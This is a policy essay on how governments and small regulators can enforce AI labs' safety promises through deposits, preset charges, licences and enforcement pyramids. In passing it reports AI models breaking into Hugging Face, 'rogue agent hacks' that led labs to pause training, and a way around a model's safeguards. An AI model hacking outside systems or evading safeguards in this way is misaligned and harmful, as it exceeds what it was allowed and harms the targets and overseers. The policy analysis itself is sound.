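A government order can force a company to withdraw new models within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

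No supplier of chips or cloud computing seems to have cut off a lab over safety, and suppliers would lose a great deal by doing so. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and Amazon and Alphabet have billions of dollars at stake in the company (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Governments are more likely to act. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though for strategic reasons.

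Investors could lose more money than any regulator can demand. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 1 percent fall in that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion, about six times Anthropic's largest possible EU fine. Founders and employees also own shares, so the people who decide whether to keep a promise would bear some of the loss.

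Investors and customers so far seem to care more about sales and quality than about safety. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Its total revenue still grew by half between the second and third quarters, and the company told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. Growth stopped after a product disappointed customers. This fits the British finding that a company's reputation suffers little when it harms outsiders, although some customers may have left unnoticed while many more arrived.

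Anthropic's customers reacted more visibly to the Pentagon's ban, perhaps because it created a legal risk for them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An official finding may therefore affect business customers' decisions when news of the same conduct would not.

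Staff can act even faster. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The board had said Altman was not consistently candid with it, so staff pressure overturned an attempt to hold a leader to account. Even if a government protects whistleblowers, it can't count on employees to take its side.

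Insurance comes last because labs can't buy enough of it. They already expect to bear a catastrophic loss themselves, so insurers have little cover to withdraw.

### Why the same penalty hurts some companies more

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the European Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. A 12 percent chance of that fine would then be enough to deter a breach that gained Google $1.4 billion, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI. A diversified group also has advertising sales and local offices that a small state can reach, but losing one AI product in one country would hurt it less.

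OpenAI depends far more on selling access to its models. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The largest EU fine would equal the cash OpenAI expects to use in about twelve days. Falling behind a rival is much more dangerous, because OpenAI needs growth to attract new money and is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

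OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Before such a sale, a company has to tell buyers about serious legal threats. If an open investigation had cut the price of Anthropic's shares by 1 percent, the company and any selling shareholders would have received about $810 million less. A regulator with limited powers may have the most influence in the months before a listing, provided its investigation is real and the company expects investors to notice.

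Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares, but they may not be able to direct its managers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Managers could therefore keep an expensive promise that other shareholders opposed, or break one that those shareholders wanted kept.

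A developer that releases its weights for download has less to lose afterwards, because it may earn nothing from the copies people already have. A government can still penalise the developer's other business. Amazon, which released its first open model, Ergo, in early December, has a huge cloud and retail business, while a small specialist may have little beyond the model.

### What a country's market is worth

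A rough way to estimate how much a country matters to a lab is to assume that its share of the lab's sales matches its share of the world economy. A country that produces $60 billion a year accounts for about 0.05 percent of the world economy. The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia, which include Indonesia and Malaysia, together account for about 3.5 percent, and the European Union accounts for about 18 percent.

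| Market | OpenAI's yearly sales | Anthropic's yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Small state | $25 million | $41 million |
| ASEAN | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| European Union | $9 billion | $14.6 billion |

The figures for the small state and ASEAN are probably too high, because poorer customers tend to spend a smaller share of their income on AI. Even at these figures, a year of sales in the small state is worth less to either lab than the extra revenue a successful new model brings in in one day.

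That limits what the small state can ask for. A lab would probably hire a local lawyer and file an annual audit report to keep $25 million of sales, but it would not delay a model worldwide. It might also leave the country if it feared that larger countries would copy an expensive demand. That fear can also help the small state, because a lab may settle quickly to stop a ban from spreading. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did.

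Countries acting as a bloc could ask for much more than one acting alone. Losing the ASEAN market for a year would cost OpenAI more than the largest EU fine, and losing the European market for a year would cost it six times that fine. The Commission's strongest threat is therefore to keep a model off the market. However, every member of a bloc would have to keep the service out, and each would be tempted to let it back in for its own users.

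### Pauses that no law required

Labs sometimes accept costs much larger than the fines they face. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

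If the November delay holds up the finished model for as long, it will cost Anthropic between $233 million and $2.3 billion, based on the estimates above. The true cost could be lower because Anthropic can still sell its current models, use the idle chips for other work, and perhaps make up some of the time later.

Concern about safety explains much of what the companies did. The August pauses followed real failures, and both companies also changed how they worked. OpenAI added monitoring that warns staff of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve the warning in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November the company moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects.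 A company that cared only about appearances could have done less. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Reputation probably mattered as well. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers to a better model. Anthropic's shares were 45 percent above their initial price four days after Amodei announced the delay. Investors had not abandoned the company, but that figure doesn't show whether the delay affected the price.

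The companies also had reason to fear the government. Anthropic had lost two models to a government order in June, and after the summer's incidents more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed a letter asking Washington to help build a way to slow AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Amodei called for legal guardrails in the same essay that announced the delay. Such support for regulation makes more sense from a company that wants the same limits on its rivals than from one that pauses early to avoid a stricter rule. Shared limits would also make its own restraint less of a competitive disadvantage.

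The August pauses fit all three explanations about equally well. The November delay is better evidence of real concern, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That is the company's own account, and a six-week delay would hurt a lab with fast-growing sales and $81 billion of new money less than it would hurt most labs. A government can't assume that OpenAI would do the same while its sales are flat.

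### If winning the race is worth more than any fine

The estimates so far count only ordinary sales. Some people in the industry expect that the first company to build AI far beyond human ability will gain a lead that no rival could ever close. If executives believe this, a fine based on revenue is far too small to deter them.

Suppose a lab expects to gain $10 trillion by being first, and thinks that skipping six weeks of safety work would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. The breach is worth $100 billion to the lab, about 67 times OpenAI's largest EU fine. If the lab had a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it, which is more than Anthropic's value when it listed and more than any company could pay.

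A lab that paused alone would also fall behind, technically and commercially, without making AI as a whole safer, according to a report that Fudan University summarises. The report therefore proposes that leading labs in several countries stop together, with checks on whether they have done so. Amodei calls even six weeks very substantial in a field where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

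The $10 trillion figure is made up, and nobody can observe how much a six-week lead changes the chance of winning. The voluntary pauses also suggest that labs are willing to give up some time. Still, the objection holds as long as executives believe the prize is very large, and some of them talk as if they do.

A company can pay a fine and keep its lead, but an order to stop takes the lead away. If six weeks are worth $100 billion to a lab, losing them costs it about $100 billion, regardless of the fines in the statute. The penalty rises with the value of the lead, and the government doesn't have to estimate that value or collect any money.

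Orders deter companies only if there is a good chance that a broken promise will be detected and proved. If a lab gains six weeks by breaking a promise and has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, an order would have to stop its work for 120 weeks to offset the gain. If the chance were one in two, twelve weeks would be enough. An order that takes effect before a dangerous model is released can also prevent the harm, even if the threat of the order did not deter the company.

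The June order shows how quickly this can work. Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasons but disabled the models the same day. The Trump administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac quotes. Before access returned, Anthropic added a new filter to block attempts to exploit the models, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

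It also shows how an order can go wrong. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow way around one model's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The complaint apparently came from another company. If a competitor's report can take a lab's best model off the market within hours, competitors will have a strong incentive to send more reports. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

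The order restricted who could use two finished models. Stopping a training run is harder, because a lab can train in private and someone has to inspect its data centres. Only the country that hosts them can readily send inspectors or cut the power. An order against one country's labs may also help another country's labs, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A small state with no large data centres can stop only the local service, which costs the lab about $25 million a year but doesn't change its position relative to its competitors.

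## Choosing and ordering the penalties

A government can use more than one of the four tools, starting with the one that does the least damage if officials have made a mistake and moving to a harsher one if the company does nothing. The order depends on what each tool requires of the regulator and how much it harms the company.

| | Public naming | Procurement exclusion | Licence condition | Liability trigger |
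|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise needed | Low for a list of missing documents, high for safety grades | Low if sellers must hold a certificate | Low for a company licence, high for a model licence | Low for deception, high for negligence |
| Speed | Days | Hours to days | Days to weeks, once a licensing law exists | Usually years |
| Cost to the company | Small unless customers, investors or officials react | Its sales to that government | Up to all its sales in that country | From nothing to billions, if the state can collect |
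| Risk of error | Low for facts, high for grades | Low for an expired certificate, high for suspicions about a model | Low for a missed deadline, high for a verdict on safety | Moderate: both sides get a hearing, but experts may disagree |
| Risk of political abuse | Moderate | High | High, especially for blocking | Lower, if judges are independent |
| Strength of evidence | Good in pollution and workplace safety, weak for AI | Moderate, mostly from firms that depend on public buyers | Good for clinics, moderate for telecoms | Weak, mostly single cases |

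These ratings are judgements, based mostly on cases from other fields.

Penalties that can be imposed quickly are also the easiest to misuse. The Pentagon's ban hurt Anthropic before any court had ruled on it. But going through the courts can be slow. Indonesia did so with its fire cases, and years later it had collected little of the money. A sensible compromise is for regulators to impose only small, reversible penalties quickly, such as a stop on new subscriptions, and to leave anything bigger to a judge.

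A regulator without engineers can most reliably enforce duties to produce documents. It can make these duties more relevant to safety by requiring a document that only a competent outsider could produce, such as an auditor's report on a particular test.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, gave the best-known account of when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. They thought it should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if the company fails to cooperate. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, list the usual steps as persuasion, a warning, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and withdrawal of the licence. The steps form a pyramid because the regulator uses the gentle ones at the base often and the severe ones at the top rarely. If the company reforms,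 the regulator moves back down.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the harsher a regulator's top penalty, the less often the regulator has to use it, because a company can see what it risks by refusing to comply. This is attractive to an agency with few staff, because most companies should settle after a letter, leaving officials free to deal with the few that don't.

The levels also suit different reasons for breaking a rule, as Braithwaite (2005) explains in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*. Conversation works on managers who want to comply, and fines work on managers who weigh costs against gains. If managers are not competent to run a dangerous operation, neither will help, and the regulator has to stop them from running it.

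Poor states often can't impose the upper steps on a large company. Braithwaite proposes that they bring in outside organisations instead of imposing harsher penalties themselves. The state first relies on the company to regulate itself. If that fails, the state brings in two partners, such as a campaign group and a professional body, then two more, and so on. The partners can include foreign agencies. For example, Braithwaite suggests that a developing country's aviation regulator could get the US Federal Aviation Administration to stand up to an airline that flouts local safety standards.

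An AI regulator could similarly tell the company's auditor about a breach, then its insurer and largest local customers, and then California's attorney general or the European Commission, either of which can impose a far larger penalty. Braithwaite expects such partners to make bribery harder too, since an official can't quietly drop a case that several other organisations are following.

The evidence for this version is thin. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a page on his website, lists research supporting the general approach, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and more than a hundred working papers on tax, many based on qualitative evaluations. But the 2005 essay illustrates the networked pyramid with examples and doesn't test it. Braithwaite also concedes that campaign groups in poor countries have less money for this work. The Chinese experiment with public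 complaints supports part of the idea, though only for regulators that already had proof of a violation and the power to punish it. Partners also have their own priorities. California's attorney general, for example, works for Californians.

### When the top step is not believable

A penalty can be too severe to use. Baldwin and Black give the example of withdrawing a major utility's licence, which a regulator could never do because too many people depend on the service.

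Suppose a lab makes a profit of $12.5 million a year in a small country, and the audit report that its licence requires would cost $1 million. Losing the licence for a year would cost the lab that year's profit. But if the lab thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ministers would let the regulator suspend the licence, the expected penalty is $625,000, and it doesn't file the report. A three-month stop on new subscriptions might cost it $1.5 million. If the lab puts the chance of that at 80 percent, the expected penalty is $1.2 million, and it files. A weak regulator should therefore put most of its effort into the harshest penalty that it would actually impose.

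Gradual escalation also fails when the first breach does all the damage. A warning letter is too late once a company has published the weights of a dangerous model. Baldwin and Black accept that a regulator may have to go straight to the top of the pyramid where a risk is potentially catastrophic. Braithwaite keeps the presumption in favour of talking first even for nuclear power plants, but allows a regulator to override it for compelling reasons. A regulator without engineers can't easily tell when it has such a reason, so it would need someone else to make that finding.

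Another objection is that the pyramid can be unfair. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who points out that a company's punishment under the pyramid depends on its cooperation, however serious the breach. A lab that hid a grave incident and then apologised could receive a lighter penalty than one that filed a form late and argued about it. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the charge for each kind of breach in advance and letting cooperation affect only whether the regulator escalates to heavier penalties.

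Fixed charges also limit corruption. Braithwaite calls his own approach "worrying" in corrupt societies because it gives officials more discretion, and so more opportunities to take bribes. Two experiments with the pollution regulator in Gujarat help show where discretion is useful and where a rule works better.

### Extra inspections that changed little

The first experiment, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), tested whether more inspections would make factories obey pollution limits. According to J-PAL's summary of the project, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to extra inspections and left the other 479 under the existing system.

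Each plant in the first group got an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. An environmental engineer and a scientist carried out the inspections. The regulator could not choose which plants received these extra visits. These plants got more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their compliance rose only slightly.

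Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the random visits were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it found more of the extreme violators, which it was prepared to punish severely. On random visits, it was more likely to find moderate violations, which seldom led to serious penalties.

They then modeled how the regulator picked its targets. They estimated that half of the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as random ones. That figure depends on the model, but the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

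The regulator did all this with poor information about how much each plant polluted. Even a rough idea of where to look apparently helped. An AI regulator with no engineers may lack even that, but it has only a handful of companies to watch and can check all their deadlines. It would gain little from checking twice as often if missing a deadline had no consequences.

### Deposits and preset charges in Surat

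The second experiment changed what happened after a violation. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the same regulator on a market for dust emissions from factories in Surat. All 318 plants in the study burned solid fuel, mostly coal, and had to install devices that measured their emissions continuously. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules.

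The regulator capped total emissions from plants in the market at 280 tonnes a month, and later at 170. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The regulator gave away permits for 80 percent of the cap and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade permits. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic.

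Enforcement followed a fixed sequence:

- Before trading began, every plant had to pay a deposit, which for most was 200,000 rupees, or about $2,800.
- After each period, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed.
- The regulator then charged any plant that was short 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, twice the highest price a permit could reach.
- It took the money from the deposit, and the plant had to top the deposit up again.
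- If a plant's device stopped sending data, the regulator filled the gap with an estimate that became harsher as more data went missing.

Plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Before the market, only 66 percent of the same plants had met the old limit on pollution concentration. The two figures measure compliance with different rules, and a plant could comply with the new one by buying permits instead of cleaning up. Emissions are a better measure, and the market plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the comparison plants. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that the market lowered the cost of any given level of pollution control by 11 percent.

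The regulator had to show early that it would enforce its rules. Two plants were short of permits in the first period. One paid and topped up its deposit. The other was 3,260 kilograms short and had never paid a deposit, so the regulator ordered it to close. The plant then paid the deposit and a charge of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and reopened after two weeks. The deposit was tiny for factories whose yearly sales averaged around $10 million, so the threat of closure probably mattered a lot.

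In an earlier trial, measurement alone did not reduce pollution. Plants that installed monitoring devices polluted as much as plants without them, because the old rules didn't let the regulator penalise a plant based on the readings.

The experiment tested all parts of the market together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the automatic charges. Some came from a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old limits. Greenstone and colleagues credit the high compliance to immediate penalties and a rule that left officials no choice about the amount. The old system's severe penalties were costly to impose, and officials used them rarely and unpredictably.

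Automatic rules can also produce wrong results. When the market reopened after the lockdown, many plants were still shut, but the rule for missing data gave them high estimated emissions. The regulator accepted their complaints and gave them extra permits. Without them, 37 idle plants would have broken the rules.

### What carries over to AI

The deposit is the most useful feature to copy. It puts some of a foreign lab's money within the state's reach before any dispute, so the state can almost certainly collect a penalty up to the size of the deposit. It is also cheap for an honest company. A $1 million deposit costs a lab about $100,000 a year if the money could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, and less if the state pays interest.

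Preset charges suit duties to file documents, because an official can count how many days late a report is as easily as a device can weigh dust. The week allowed for buying permits could become a week's grace for filing, and the rule on missing data could become a rule that failing to file counts as a breach.

The trading does not carry over to AI, because a lab that pays a rival to run more safety tests hasn't made its own model safer, whereas a factory that pays another to cut dust still improves the city's air. No device measures how well a company tested a model, so a charge for a bad test can't be automatic. Researchers and officials also spent close to ten years preparing for Surat's market, writing standards for the dust monitors and testing them. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has started on a second market in Ahmedabad, which should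 be quicker to build.

### A design for ten officials

Suppose a small country has an AI regulator with ten staff and no AI engineers. Four handle filings and deadlines, two are lawyers, one manages deposits and charges, one takes reports from victims and insiders, one deals with auditors and foreign regulators, and one is in charge. The law requires any AI company with many local users to hold a licence. To get one, a company pays a $1 million deposit and agrees to publish a yearly safety report, disclose serious incidents within 72 hours and run the safety tests it has publicly promised.

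In the table, E marks a step that has some evidence behind it from another field, and J marks one that rests on judgement.

| | Safety report not published | Incident not disclosed | Disputed safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No report on the company's website by 31 March (J) | The company knew of a serious incident for more than 72 hours and didn't report it (J) | Two auditors find that the company didn't run the test it promised, or it refuses them access (J) |
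| Source of proof | A dated copy of the website (J) | The victim's records, the company's logs or an insider's documents (J) | Reports by auditors whom the regulator picks by lot and pays from a levy (E) |
| First response | Private notice, with seven days to publish (E) | Private notice, with seven days to explain and hand over logs (J) | A request for the test records, then the audits (J) |
| Escalation | Public listing (E) and $20,000 a day from the deposit (E), then a stop on new subscriptions after 30 days (E) | $250,000 from the deposit, public listing, and the file goes to larger regulators (J) | Publication of both audits and a $250,000 charge (J), then a stop on new subscriptions (E) |
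| Appeal | Quick correction of factual errors (E), then a court within 14 days (J) | A court within 14 days (J) | A court within 30 days, which may appoint a third auditor (J) |
| Route back | Publish the report, pay the charge and top up the deposit (E) | File a full account and top up the deposit (J) | Run the test, publish the result and top up the deposit (E) |

The penalties for a missing report have the most evidence behind them. Indonesian factories began to improve after a private warning, and the deposit and the charges come from Surat. Brazil's ban on new phone lines supports the stop on new subscriptions, though less firmly. The amounts and time limits are guesses. At $20,000 a day, a company that ignored the notice would have paid $1 million after 50 days, as much as the report would have cost it, and its deposit would be gone. If it refused to pay a new deposit, the regulator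 could ask a judge to suspend its licence, with extra time for hospitals and ministries to switch.

Hidden incidents are harder to penalize because officials first have to learn of them. A company that confesses late should pay less than one that officials catch. If about one in five hidden incidents comes to light, the charge for a late confession should be no more than a fifth of the full $250,000 charge, or $50,000. Even the full charge is small for a frontier lab, which might lose far more from bad publicity, so the main threat is that the regulator will refer the case to a larger regulator.

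Rewards for insiders would help only a little here. Braithwaite recommends copying an American law that gives whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. That law brought in more than $12 billion between 1986, when Congress revised it, and 2003. But if the government recovered $250,000, the largest reward would be $62,500, which won't persuade many engineers to risk their careers and shares.

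For the disputed test, officials ask for the company's published promise and its records, but never decide whether the test was good enough. Having no records is itself a breach. If the company has records, two auditors separately check only whether it ran the test it described, on the model it released, and reported the result accurately. Gujarat's audit experiment supports the way the regulator chooses and pays these auditors.

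Requiring both auditors to agree protects innocent companies but weakens deterrence. Suppose each auditor catches 70 percent of guilty companies and wrongly blames 10 percent of innocent ones. With one auditor, breaking the promise raises the chance of a penalty by 60 percentage points. If two auditors judge independently and both must agree, they catch 49 percent of the guilty and blame 1 percent of the innocent, so breaking the promise raises the chance by 48 points. Raising the charge by a quarter restores the deterrence, and far fewer innocent companies pay. Auditors in such a small field will make some of the same mistakes, so the real protection will be weaker. If the two disagree, the regulator should publish both reports and charge nothing.

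The regulator could skip steps in one case. If the authorities in a lab's home country, or another regulator named in the law, order the lab to withdraw a model as dangerous, the local regulator could block that model the same day. The block would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. This proposal is based entirely on judgement.

### If the company leaves

A company can avoid all of this by leaving the country. The lab in the example makes $12.5 million a year there, while the report and the deposit cost it about $1.1 million. The lab has good reason to stay, unless it fears that bigger markets will copy the rules.

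In a much smaller market, the lab might not earn enough to cover those costs. If half of its sales are profit, it needs about $2.2 million of local sales to break even, and below that it would do better to leave. The law should therefore exempt companies with small local sales, or accept a report they have already filed elsewhere. Several countries could also share one licence and one deposit.

The regulator should keep the deposit for perhaps 90 days after a company leaves, in case an old breach is discovered, and then return whatever is left. A company that abandons its deposit loses at most $1 million, and the state then has no further leverage over the company.

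A company's threat to leave may do more damage than its departure, because ministers may offer an exemption to keep the service. Preset charges make a quiet exemption harder, because officials cannot waive them and a minister would have to change a published rule, though a determined government could still do so.

### If an official wants to punish a critic

A communications minister might tell the regulator to punish a lab whose chief executive criticised the minister on television. If the lab's report is on the website, the officials have no violation to charge it with. Under the same rules, the Pentagon could not have excluded Anthropic, because the company had missed no deadline and hidden no incident.

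The minister could try selective enforcement instead, charging the critic for being two days late while ignoring a friendlier company that was ten days late. To prevent this, the regulator should publish a log of every deadline, filing and charge for every company. The critic could then use this record to challenge the charge in court.

Audits are easier to abuse, since even an innocent company loses time and may get a wrong result. The regulator could audit one company chosen at random each year, and allow an extra audit only after a written complaint with documents attached. No company should face more than one extra audit a year. These limits give up some of the benefit that Gujarat's inspectors got from choosing their own targets. That loss seems acceptable where officials know little about the companies anyway and a minister may be choosing the targets for them.

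Licence renewals also need protection, because an official can punish a company just by not processing its application. The law could make renewal automatic unless the regulator refuses it, with reasons, within 30 days.

None of this stops a minister who goes around the regulator, as Nigeria's attorney general did with his separate demand on MTN. If the courts do what the minister wants, the appeals in the table won't help either. A country in that position should probably leave out the power to suspend a licence and use only the published list and the daily charges, which would deter less but give the minister much less to misuse.
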